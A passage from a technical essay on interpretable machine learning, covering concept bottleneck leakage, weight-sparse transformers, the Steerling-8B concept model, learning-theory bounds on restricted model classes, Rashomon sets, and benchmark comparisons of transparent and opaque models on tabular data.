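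The most direct remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before the final rule receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as a makeshift form of the information bottleneck, a more general principle that balances keeping information about one factor against compressing everything else. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports less leakage when developers fix in advance which concepts may influence one another and which may influence the label.

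Removing leakage can reduce accuracy. Rounding the 100 patients' scores makes every score 1 and lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%. *In Defense of Information Leakage* notes that accuracy can fall substantially when the final rule can use only the bottleneck. When an interpretable network leaks, some of its accuracy may come from information outside its named concepts. This complicates a 2021 claim by Rudin and colleagues that many interpretable vision networks, including concept bottlenecks, had lost no accuracy.

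Rounding would not have helped the second hospital either. The detector that looks for the machine's mark would simply output 1 instead of 0.9.

### Language models with very few connections

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in small units called tokens and predict the next one. Their behavior depends on weights, the learned numbers that connect parts of the network. An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses almost all of its weights, and a single neuron may take part in many unrelated tasks.

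In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set most weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest in every part of the network. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Unlike a concept bottleneck, this restriction covers the entire network, but nobody assigns meanings to the parts in advance, so people have to work them out afterwards.

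The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average value. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's components badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

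The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Understanding a restricted model let people foresee a failure on unusual inputs, which is the benefit described in premise 1. However, the researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

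In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how much of a weight-sparse transformer people could describe without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, found where in a text the transformer's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then checked the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it did not.

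For example, suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies leaves an excess error of 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.009, those places account for 10%. The rule scores 0.8, the lower of 80% and 100% minus 10%, and passes the threshold of 0.75. The rule must also keep passing on new text and may not apply to more than half of all positions.

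By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a reliable description, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model and 1.5% in a dense model of the same design. Sparsity helped, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that passed. A rule about when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

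Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so even their goal is several generations behind the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the existing sparse models' computation remain unexplained.

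### Language models with a concept bottleneck

Other developers have put a concept bottleneck into a language model. The largest example here is Steerling-8B, which has eight billion weights and which Guide Labs released in February 2026. Its text processing takes place in a transformer that remains opaque. Just before the model chooses a token, a concept module splits the transformer's output into three parts and adds them up again. If $\hat{k}$ is the part from named concepts, $\hat{u}$ the part from unnamed concepts that the model found by itself, and ε whatever is left over, then the score of a possible token y is

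$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat{k}\;+\;W_y\cdot\hat{u}\;+\;W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ is the token's own list of weights, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is exact, so a user can see how many points each concept added. Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, say explicitly that this does not make the whole model understandable.

Steerling has over 33,000 named concepts. No team could label a trillion tokens by hand, so another neural network did it. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that relying on an outside language model to select concepts brings back the problem of trusting a black box. In a small blind test, people who saw the words typical of a concept rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The test did not measure whether Steerling's internal variables match the names.

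Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876, the average share of a token's score that comes from concepts, both named and unnamed. If a token gets 7 points from concepts and 1 from the remainder, its concept contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, whether 3 of those 7 points come from named concepts or none do. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the model's behavior a person can put into words.

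At first, pushing the model toward one of 72 randomly chosen concepts made the concept appear more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but the text became less coherent. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The team then trained the model specifically to respond to such pushes, which improved both the strength of the concept and the quality of the text in a trial run.

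The remainder ε is the kind of bypass that causes problems in image models. Removing it would have raised the concept contribution to 1 by definition, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the loss in capability was too large. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar choice in CB-LLM, another system, which has an unnamed pathway beside its bottleneck. CB-LLM's developers train that pathway not to contain information about the named concepts.

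Guide Labs reports that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling solves 44.4% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test and 8.5% of the short programming problems in HumanEval. Leading models have solved over 90% of both since 2024. Much of that gap comes from Steerling's small size and limited training, which included too little math and code, so the gap doesn't measure how much the bottleneck lowers performance.

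### Whether such restrictions can scale

Madsen and colleagues tried to measure that penalty by training small models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays constant as scale increases. The module makes up about 89% of the weights in a model with ten million weights and 4% in Steerling, and it would make up under 1% in the largest models. *From Found to Designed* (2026) also argues that developers should build concepts into language models instead of trying to recover them after training.

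The evidence for a fixed overhead is incomplete because, at full size, Guide Labs compared Steerling with other developers' models, which differ from it in more than the module. The falling percentage is also less reassuring than it seems, because it comes from restricting only the last step while the opaque transformer that computes the concept scores keeps growing. Gao and colleagues restrict the whole network, which adds far more overhead.

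Their figures support the opposite view, that people will be able to understand the most capable models only by analyzing them after training. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a frontier model with their method. *Concept Layers* adds that companies already rely on existing language models and that changing the architecture would disrupt their systems, so it proposes adding concepts to those models.

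Analyzing a network after training can also fail. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different features. In their view, researchers use such tools to look for a readable structure that training did not require the model to have.

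Gao and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches. They trained a sparse model and "bridges" that translate between its internal activity and that of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second test, on Python punctuation, had a weaker effect. They suggest training such sparse partners for narrow but important behaviors, such as deception, when a full account of the model would be impractical. They acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case neither restricting a model nor analyzing it afterwards would make it fully understandable.

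## Why restricting the class may or may not cost accuracy

According to Premise 4, the accuracy lost is worth the safety gained, but restricting the class does not always reduce accuracy. A restriction can never lower approximation error, but it often lowers estimation error, so total error may rise or fall. The outcome depends mainly on how much data there is, how noisy the labels are, and whether a small function can come close to the best large one. Rudin and her colleagues argue that noisy tabular problems usually have a simple model that is about as accurate as any other. Their argument does not extend to images, and it does not show that the simple model is free of spurious components.

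### Transparency as a constraint on learning

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) leaves interpretability undefined and assumes only that someone can judge whether each function in a class H is interpretable. The functions that pass form a subset $H_I$, and the developer minimizes the empirical risk over $H_I$ instead of H. For example, H might contain all decision trees and $H_I$ only those with at most ten leaves. The judgment may depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training data.

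The best function in a subset cannot be better than the best function in the whole class:

$$\min_{h\in H_I}R(h)\;\ge\;\min_{h\in H}R(h)$$

The ideal predictor f* is the same whether or not the class is restricted, so the restriction cannot reduce approximation error. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes the loss of expressivity as a fundamental drawback of interpretable models. But the restriction lowers accuracy only if one of the excluded functions is better than all those that remain. If defaults depend only on missed payments, a lender loses no accuracy by excluding decision trees with more than ten leaves.

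Estimation error can fall because a smaller class offers fewer functions that look better on the training data than they are. Let G(H) be the largest gap between empirical and true risk for any function in H. The learned function ĥ has the lowest empirical risk, and h* has the lowest true risk, so

$$R(\hat{h})\;\le\;\hat{R}(\hat{h})+G(H)\;\le\;\hat{R}(h^*)+G(H)\;\le\;R(h^*)+2G(H)$$

The first and last steps follow from the definition of G(H). The middle step holds because ĥ fits the training data at least as well as h* does. Estimation error is therefore at most 2G(H). Restricting the class cannot raise this bound, because the largest gap in a subset cannot exceed the largest gap in the whole class. The estimation error itself may not fall, since an algorithm often does much better than the worst case.

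### The finite-class bound

If H contains a finite number of functions, a standard result limits G(H). For one function chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its error rate on n random examples differs from its true error rate by more than t with a probability of at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. The probability that this happens to at least one of |H| functions is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

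$$G(H)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The table gives the results for 5,000 training examples and δ = 0.05. The class size in the middle row is roughly that of trees with ten yes-or-no features and up to four successive questions.

| Number of functions | Its natural logarithm | Limit on the gap | Limit on estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 13.8 | 4.2 points | 8.4 points |
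| 10²⁰ | 46.1 | 7.1 points | 14.1 points |
| 10³⁰ | 69.1 | 8.5 points | 17.1 points |

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, a class with 10²⁴ times as many functions has a limit only about twice as high. The class of four-question trees is closer to the largest class in the table than to the smallest, although a person could read any tree in it. More data lowers the limit for every class, and with 500,000 examples each limit would be a tenth as large.

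The bound assumes that the training examples and future cases come independently from the same distribution. If the lender moves into a new region, the limit of 4.2 points no longer applies. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, for which the formula gives a gap of about 4,700 percentage points. Error rates cannot differ by more than 100 points, so the bound gives no information about how well the network will do on future cases.

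### When accuracy drops, holds or improves

Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between interpretability and accuracy is possible. If there are far more examples than the complexity of H requires, estimation error is already small, and restricting the class can barely reduce it. Accuracy then drops unless $H_I$ contains a function about as good as the best in H. With a moderate amount of data, the restriction may reduce estimation error by at least as much as it increases approximation error.

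In an invented example, the best flexible model has an error rate of 20% and the best transparent one 22%. With 500 training examples, estimation error adds 8 points for the flexible model and 3 for the transparent one. Both amounts shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

| Training examples | Flexible class | Transparent class | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
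| 500 | 20 + 8 = 28% | 22 + 3 = 25% | 3 points better |
| 3,125 | 20 + 3.2 = 23.2% | 22 + 1.2 = 23.2% | None |
| 50,000 | 20 + 0.8 = 20.8% | 22 + 0.3 = 22.3% | 1.5 points worse |

A hospital with 500 patients and an insurer with 50,000 could thus both be right in reaching opposite conclusions about the same two methods.

Estimation error does not always shrink this slowly. When H contains a function that makes no mistakes, a function with a true error rate above t fits all n examples with a probability of at most $e^{-nt}$. Multiplying by |H| and solving for t as before gives a limit of

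$$R(\hat{h})\;\le\;\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For 10³⁰ functions and 5,000 examples, this is only 1.4%. If a transparent class of 10⁶ functions contains no perfect function, the earlier formula still applies, so the class can have an estimation error of up to 8.4 points on top of its approximation error. Dziugaite and colleagues warn that the slower rate can then cancel the benefit of the smaller class. Restriction is therefore least likely to improve accuracy when a flexible model can be almost perfect.

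Their analysis also leaves out developers who look at the trained model before deciding what is acceptable, as premise 3 requires. A doctor who rejects any model in which asthma lowers the risk of death, because she already knows asthma is dangerous, has in effect fixed the acceptable functions before training. But if she smooths a curve because it looks odd in this sample, her choice depends on the training data, and the bounds no longer apply.

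### The cost of finding the best small model

The analysis so far assumes that the algorithm finds the function with the lowest empirical risk. If it doesn't, the excess empirical risk is called optimization error. Small models are often harder to optimize than large ones. *RS-ORT* (2025), which presents a search algorithm for regression trees, cites Hyafil and Rivest's 1976 proof that constructing an optimal binary decision tree is NP-complete. Every known exact method can therefore become extremely slow as the problem grows.

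Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which requiring a readable model makes learning slow. Suppose a lender wants a formula with three terms, such as "predict default if the applicant has missed a payment and has high debts, or is unemployed and has no savings, or is new to the job and already has two loans". Even if a perfect such formula exists, no known algorithm can always find a good one in a reasonable time when there are many features.

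The lender can make the problem easier by accepting a longer formula. The three terms are equivalent to a list of clauses that must all be true, each taking one condition from every term, such as "missed a payment, or unemployed, or new to the job". Three terms with two conditions each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses, and with five conditions each they give 125. Twenty yes-or-no features and their negations give 40 possible conditions, and so 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 possible clauses. An algorithm can start with all of them and delete every clause that is false for some applicant who defaulted. This is fast, but it takes more examples, and the remaining list may be too long to read.

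Developers usually avoid the full search for decision trees by using a greedy method, which picks the question that best separates the labels at the current fork and never reconsiders it. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish et al., 2025) cites comparisons in which optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to ten points more accurate on some datasets. A developer who tries only greedy trees may wrongly conclude that this accuracy was lost by requiring a transparent model.

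Exact methods scale poorly to hundreds of features or deep trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that GOSDT, an optimal tree method, produced much sparser trees than the standard method but needed up to 100 times as much computing time. Babbar and colleagues reduce computing time by searching all combinations of questions near the top of the tree and choosing greedily near the leaves, where a poor choice affects fewer examples. They then replace the greedy lower branches with optimal ones. Their method is over 100 times faster than the best exact methods, with a negligible loss in performance.

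### How a large Rashomon set could contain simple models

Before paying for such a search, a developer would like to know whether a simple, accurate model exists. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that one probably does if the Rashomon set, the set of nearly best functions, is large. They measure its size by the Rashomon ratio:

$$\text{Rashomon ratio}=\frac{\text{number of functions in the Rashomon set}}{\text{number of functions in the class}}$$

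For infinite classes, they use volumes instead of numbers.

In their argument, functions are points in space. For yes-or-no predictions, the distance between two functions can be the share of cases on which they disagree. Suppose every complex function has a simple function within a distance of 1%, and the Rashomon set is filled with as many separate balls of radius 1% as will fit, each centered on a complex function. Each ball then contains at least one simple function. These simple functions are all different because the balls do not overlap, and they are all accurate because the balls lie inside the Rashomon set. If four balls fit, there are at least four simple and accurate models.

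The argument works only if the error changes gradually from one function to its neighbors and simple functions approximate complex ones well. The first condition always holds with this measure of distance, since functions that disagree on 1% of cases have error rates within one percentage point of each other. The second is needed because, if the simple functions were all clustered in one part of the space, the Rashomon set could be large and still contain none of them.

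The approximation assumption is enough to guarantee that an accurate simple model exists, even if the Rashomon set is small. If every complex function has a simple neighbor within 1%, then so does the most accurate one, and this neighbor's error is at most one percentage point higher. A large Rashomon set guarantees more such models. It also makes finding one more likely if simple functions are thinly scattered, because a larger set is more likely to contain at least one of them.

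Semenova and colleagues illustrate the thinly scattered case by drawing the simple functions at random from a complex class of 100,000. If 1% of the class is accurate, 526 simple functions are enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% is accurate, 5,156 are needed. They acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class this way, and real Rashomon ratios are far smaller. In their experiments, a "large" ratio was about 10⁻³⁷%. A random selection would then need more than 10³⁹ functions, so chance cannot explain why simple models appear in the Rashomon set.

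The experiments covered 38 tabular datasets. For each, the researchers estimated the Rashomon ratio among decision trees seven levels deep, counting a tree as accurate if its training error was within five percentage points of the best they had found. They also trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to random forests. Wherever the ratio was large, all five did about as well on new data as in training, and their accuracies were within about five points of each other, though a difference of that size could matter a great deal to a hospital.

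The five methods also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios, so similar performance did not always indicate a large ratio. Semenova and colleagues suggest that the ratio may sometimes look too small because the class contains many useless functions. They still recommend running several standard methods as an easy first test, and looking for a transparent model if the results are similar.

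### When small trees can approximate a complex function

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied the approximation assumption for decision trees. They fix a target function and a simple set of questions that the trees may ask, and prove that exactly one of three cases holds:

- for some data distributions, no tree comes arbitrarily close to the target;
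- trees can come as close as desired for every distribution, but no fixed rule limits how deep they must be;
- trees of one fixed depth are enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

One example is a target that is positive inside a circle and negative outside. If a decision tree can test only a point's horizontal position, it cannot distinguish a point inside the circle from one directly above it on the outside. If it can test which side of any straight line a point lies on, it can enclose the circle in a polygon. The closer the cases lie to the edge of the circle, the more sides the polygon needs, but if an empty band surrounds the circle, a fixed number is enough. For a circle of radius 1, eight sides suffice if the band is 0.1 wide, and 23 if it is 0.01 wide.

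A developer therefore cannot assume that a small tree will approximate a complex model just because trees in general can. Whether it will depends on the target, the questions allowed and how many cases lie near the boundary. A tree that uses slanted lines may also be hard to read, since each question combines several features. The theorem concerns only whether such trees exist, not how much data or computing time it takes to find one.

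### How noise favors simpler models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why so many tabular datasets have large Rashomon ratios. They use "noise" to mean randomness in the labels. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether he happens to find a job.

Simple arithmetic shows part of the effect. If chance flips a share ρ of the labels, a model with an error rate of e now has an error rate of

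$$e'=\rho+(1-2\rho)\,e$$

With 20% of labels flipped, an error rate of 10% becomes 26% and one of 14% becomes 28.4%, so the difference between the two models shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. If the first model is the best and the Rashomon set includes every model within three points of it, the second model now belongs to the set. Noise raises the models' error rates but also brings them closer together, however much data there is.

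Semenova and colleagues describe a second effect, which depends on limited data and has four steps:

1. Noise raises the variance of the loss. In the example above, the first model's variance rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.
2. Higher variance widens the possible gap between training error and true error. For a million nearly best functions, 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, their bound on this gap rises from about 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points.
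3. The analyst notices the gap when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler class.
4. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, because the number of bad functions grows faster with complexity than the number of good ones. With a larger share of good functions, an even simpler one is more likely to exist.

They simulated the third step by adding noise to real data and choosing the depth of a greedy tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on examples held out from training. The best depth fell as the noise increased. For the fourth step, they calculated the ratios for trees and linear models on 19 datasets, and the ratios fell as the models became more complex. They also added noise to 12 datasets without changing the class, and the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average.

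The researchers acknowledge that most of the evidence for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes from experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. The third step also depends on the sample size. Flipping labels at random does not make the underlying pattern simpler, so an analyst who gets ten times as much data may have good reason to return to a complex class.

Noise also depends on which features are available, because differences that a missing feature would explain look random. A lender who can see every bank transaction may therefore benefit from a complex model even if a lender predicting the same loans from only income and education would not.

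### Rudin's reply to Breiman

In the 2001 paper that introduced the Rashomon effect, Breiman also described an "Occam dilemma", in which accurate prediction generally requires complex methods that people cannot interpret. The name refers to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect removes the dilemma, because if many different models are accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. She says this requires enough noise to produce many good models, and a simple class that can represent the functions of the complex one well enough.

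Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he compared complex models with the wrong simple ones. A linear model has to change its score by the same amount for each year of a person's age, so unlike a GAM, it cannot represent how the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. Breiman also judged decision trees by CART, the greedy method he had helped to invent in 1984. Rudin objects that a better tree may exist even if CART cannot find it, which would mean, in the terms used above, that Breiman mistook optimization error for approximation error.

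A published comment on Breiman's paper by Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair, Isaac, already supported Rudin's view. Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 applicant characteristics performed equally well on test data, and his additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm. The mathematics cannot settle which of them is right, because it doesn't show how often real problems meet her two conditions.

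### Images and other problems with little noise

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. She says labels in computer vision are not random, since a photo of a chair always has the label "chair", and she accepts that neural networks dominate such problems. With little noise, a more accurate model keeps its full advantage, and a flexible class may contain a nearly perfect function. Restricting the class reduces estimation error least in that case.

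The absence of noise only partly explains why simple models fail on images. The Rashomon set can still be large, because many neural networks can perform equally well while differing in their internal mechanisms, as Madsen and colleagues point out. The main problem is that the approximation assumption fails. A chair can appear anywhere in a photo, in any color and from any angle, so no short list of conditions on individual pixels comes close to a good network. The balls in the packing argument then contain many networks but no readable function. Semenova and colleagues concede that even their seven-level trees, which stood in for the complex class, may be unsuitable for images.

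A problem with little noise does not necessarily need a complex model. For example, a single load threshold may predict almost perfectly whether a beam will break. A noisy problem, on the other hand, can have a complicated pattern that a large dataset would reveal. Noise makes it more likely that a simple model will do, but the developer still has to check whether the simple class can represent the pattern.

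### A simple and accurate model can still be spurious

A model belongs to the Rashomon set if it does well on the training data, and a spurious component helps it do so. The existence argument therefore shows at most that some accurate model is simple, not that this model avoids the spurious pattern or that an accurate model without it exists.

When the spurious pattern is weak, the Rashomon set may contain both faulty and corrected models. In the earlier example of the acquired employees, a model that predicts a 2% resignation rate for them and 15% for everyone else has an average squared error of 0.106 on the historical records. The corrected model, which predicts 15% for everyone, has an error of 0.109. With a margin of 0.005, both are in the set, and a developer who knows about the contracts can choose the corrected model with almost no loss of accuracy. But an algorithm that minimizes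 error on these records will return the faulty model.

If a spurious pattern is strong, the Rashomon set may contain no model that avoids it. Suppose the best model that uses the pattern has an error rate of 12%, the best model without it has an error rate of 20%, and the margin is three points. Every function in the set then uses the pattern, and a larger set would only contain more models with the same fault. To avoid the pattern, the developer has to look outside the set and accept an error rate eight points higher on the old data, even if the chosen model will make fewer mistakes in use. The finite-class bound does not reveal this fault, because the spurious model performs just as well on new cases from the old distribution.

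Rudin notes that a readable model of reoffending may rest entirely on correlations, since past crimes predict future ones without causing them. A simple model may also lack other desirable properties. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) finds that it is difficult for a single nearly best model, even a sparse one, to meet several criteria of trustworthiness at once.

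## The measured accuracy cost in high-stakes settings

Premise 4 requires that the accuracy lost be worth the safety gained. For loan default and rearrest, researchers have measured a loss close to zero. Across dozens of other tabular datasets, GAMs are usually somewhat less accurate than boosted trees, and the best opaque models of 2026 are well ahead of both. Nearly all of these tests used ordinary conditions. A transparent model that scores a few points lower on them could still prevent more harm if it did better when conditions changed, but there is much less evidence about that.

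### Loan default

The credit-scoring company FICO released a set of loan records for a 2018 competition in explaining black-box models. The task is to predict whether people will default, using 23 features of their credit history. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, the organizers thought no interpretable model could be accurate on these data. Rudin and her colleagues report the following results on held-out data.

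| Model | Transparent | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | no | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Neural network with eight layers | no | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | no | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | no | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Additive risk model with two layers | yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Sparse GAM with 11 features | yes | 72.3% | 0.790 |
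| Decision tree with seven leaves | yes | about 72% | not given |

The first six rows are averages over ten test samples. Accuracy typically varied by about two percentage points between samples, which is more than most of the differences between the models. The small tree took 8.1 seconds to find and the sparse GAM 3.15 seconds.

The most accurate model in the table is transparent. The seven-leaf tree is nearly two percentage points less accurate, which would mean close to 200 more wrong predictions for the 10,459 people in the data. People can read both models, so the loss comes from making the tree very small, not from transparency in general.

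Models with similar accuracy may depend on different features. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the loss by 18% for the boosted trees but only 1% for the additive risk model. If that agency changed its method, the boosted trees' loss would probably rise much more than the additive model's, although the two models are about equally accurate on the test data.

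### Rearrest

Rudin compares COMPAS with the three-rule list that CORELS produced. On data from Broward County, the two had similar rates of false alarms and missed rearrests.

This comparison doesn't test whether complex models are more accurate. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a standard learning algorithm, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. The result shows that a secret formula with 130 inputs did no better than three rules. To assess complex models, Rudin relies on other research, which found standard and interpretable machine learning methods about equally accurate at predicting reoffending, across many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

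Equal accuracy also doesn't mean either model is good enough to use. A false alarm may keep someone in jail who would not have committed another crime, and a missed case may lead to a new victim.

### Clinical prediction

The medical results are less uniform. On the larger set of pneumonia records, GA²M was the most accurate method that Caruana and colleagues tested. On the smaller set from the 1990s, logistic regression's AUC was 0.09 lower than a neural network's, so it ranked about nine more of every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order.

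In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) argue for interpretable models throughout medicine. But they concede that scoring systems and rules that doctors can work out by hand may lack accuracy on complex data, such as scans or measurements of gene activity.

For such data, they describe an alternative method that predicts a tumor's volume from gene activity. It groups genes by biological process and learns how much weight to give each group. It was at least as accurate as a random forest and used far fewer features. Doctors can see which groups matter most, but they cannot follow the calculation within each group. The result therefore supports partially interpretable models but does not show how much accuracy a fully readable model would lose.

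### GAMs, boosted trees and tabular foundation models

The TabArena benchmark compares methods on the same 51 tabular datasets, 38 of which involve predicting a category and 13 a number. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of the competing models, reprints the full 99-entry leaderboard as of October 2026.

The main transparent method on the leaderboard is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which is a GAM built up gradually by boosting. LightGBM and CatBoost are popular programs for boosted trees. TabPFN-3.5 is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on a great many tables. A lender gives the network its past loans and a new application, and the network predicts the outcome directly, without producing a rule that anyone could read.

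TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess. A method gains points when it does better than another on a dataset, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of doing better. The benchmark also reports the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the given method's. In the table, the figures for categories are derived from those for all datasets and for numbers. TabPFN-3.5 ran with its default settings, while the other methods were tuned.

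| Method | Elo | Gap to the best, all datasets | Gap, categories | Gap, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 7.6% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| CatBoost | 1,389 | 16.9% | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| LightGBM | 1,368 | 17.7% | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| EBM | 1,220 | 21.2% | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| Random forest | 1,138 | 23.4% | 25.7% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 949 | 34.6% | 33.1% | 38.8% |

The ratings imply that LightGBM outperforms the EBM on about 70% of datasets and TabPFN-3.5 outperforms it on about 98%. But Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, not by how much, so a method that is slightly worse everywhere gets a very low rating.

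The other columns give a better idea of the size of the accuracy cost. Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.850 on a dataset, and so an error of 0.150, and the average gaps for predicting categories apply exactly. Replacing it with LightGBM's boosted trees would raise the AUC only to about 0.855, while replacing it with the foundation model TabPFN-3.5 would raise it to about 0.872. By the same calculation for predicting numbers, LightGBM's error would be about 6% lower than the EBM's, and TabPFN-3.5's about 15% lower.

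A linear model loses far more accuracy than a GAM, especially when the task is to predict a number. The measured gap between interpretable and black-box methods can therefore be large or small, depending on which interpretable method the researchers choose.

The gap also depends on the date. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best method on each dataset had on average 8.3% lower error than the strongest version of LightGBM. By October 2026, the difference was 17.1%. Newer methods had lowered the best error, although part of the change may be luck, since the best of many entries tends to look better than the best of a few. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's own developers, places it near the top on both the 36 smaller datasets, with 500 to 10,000 training examples, and the 15 larger ones. Rudin claimed in 2018 that complex models often have no significant advantage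 on structured data, and that claim now has to hold against much stronger models.

Other comparisons are more favorable to GAMs. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark to test a new GAM that includes terms for pairs of features. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They also summarize work by Kruschel and colleagues, who found seven kinds of GAM competitive with five opaque methods on 20 datasets.

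However, the model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested has a term for every pair of features. With 20 features, that makes 190 surfaces in addition to the 20 curves. Although the model is additive, few people could check all of it, so its rank is little evidence of how a model small enough to read in full would rank.

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared the two methods on 430 datasets. Neither method was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, though this advantage narrowed over time. GAMs remained competitive on smaller datasets, where the lower estimation error of a restricted class should help most.

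### How the choice of datasets affects the gap

The FICO data, which advocates often cite, may make simple models look better than they would elsewhere. Rudin and colleagues say that the dataset seems to cover an unusually difficult group of people, with a high risk of default and roughly equal numbers of defaults and repayments. They find it encouraging that interpretable models did well even on a hard problem. But Rudin's own work shows that noise brings the error rates of good models closer together, so a small tree is likely to match a neural network on a dataset where no model exceeds 74% accuracy.

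Broad benchmarks also involve selection. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on an earlier version of TabPFN, TabArena's curators chose their 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates to represent real-world tabular data. The average gap across these datasets may differ from the gap in lending or medicine. There could be no gap at a hospital with noisy records and a larger gap than average at one with detailed measurements.

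The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which methods a benchmark includes. TabArena's 99 entries include no rule list, scoring system or small decision tree, so its leaderboard does not measure how much accuracy those would lose. *TabAbax* also reports results on a newer benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets and 41 entries. BeyondArena's only transparent method is a linear model, so a reader who looked only at that benchmark would greatly overestimate the accuracy lost by requiring transparency.

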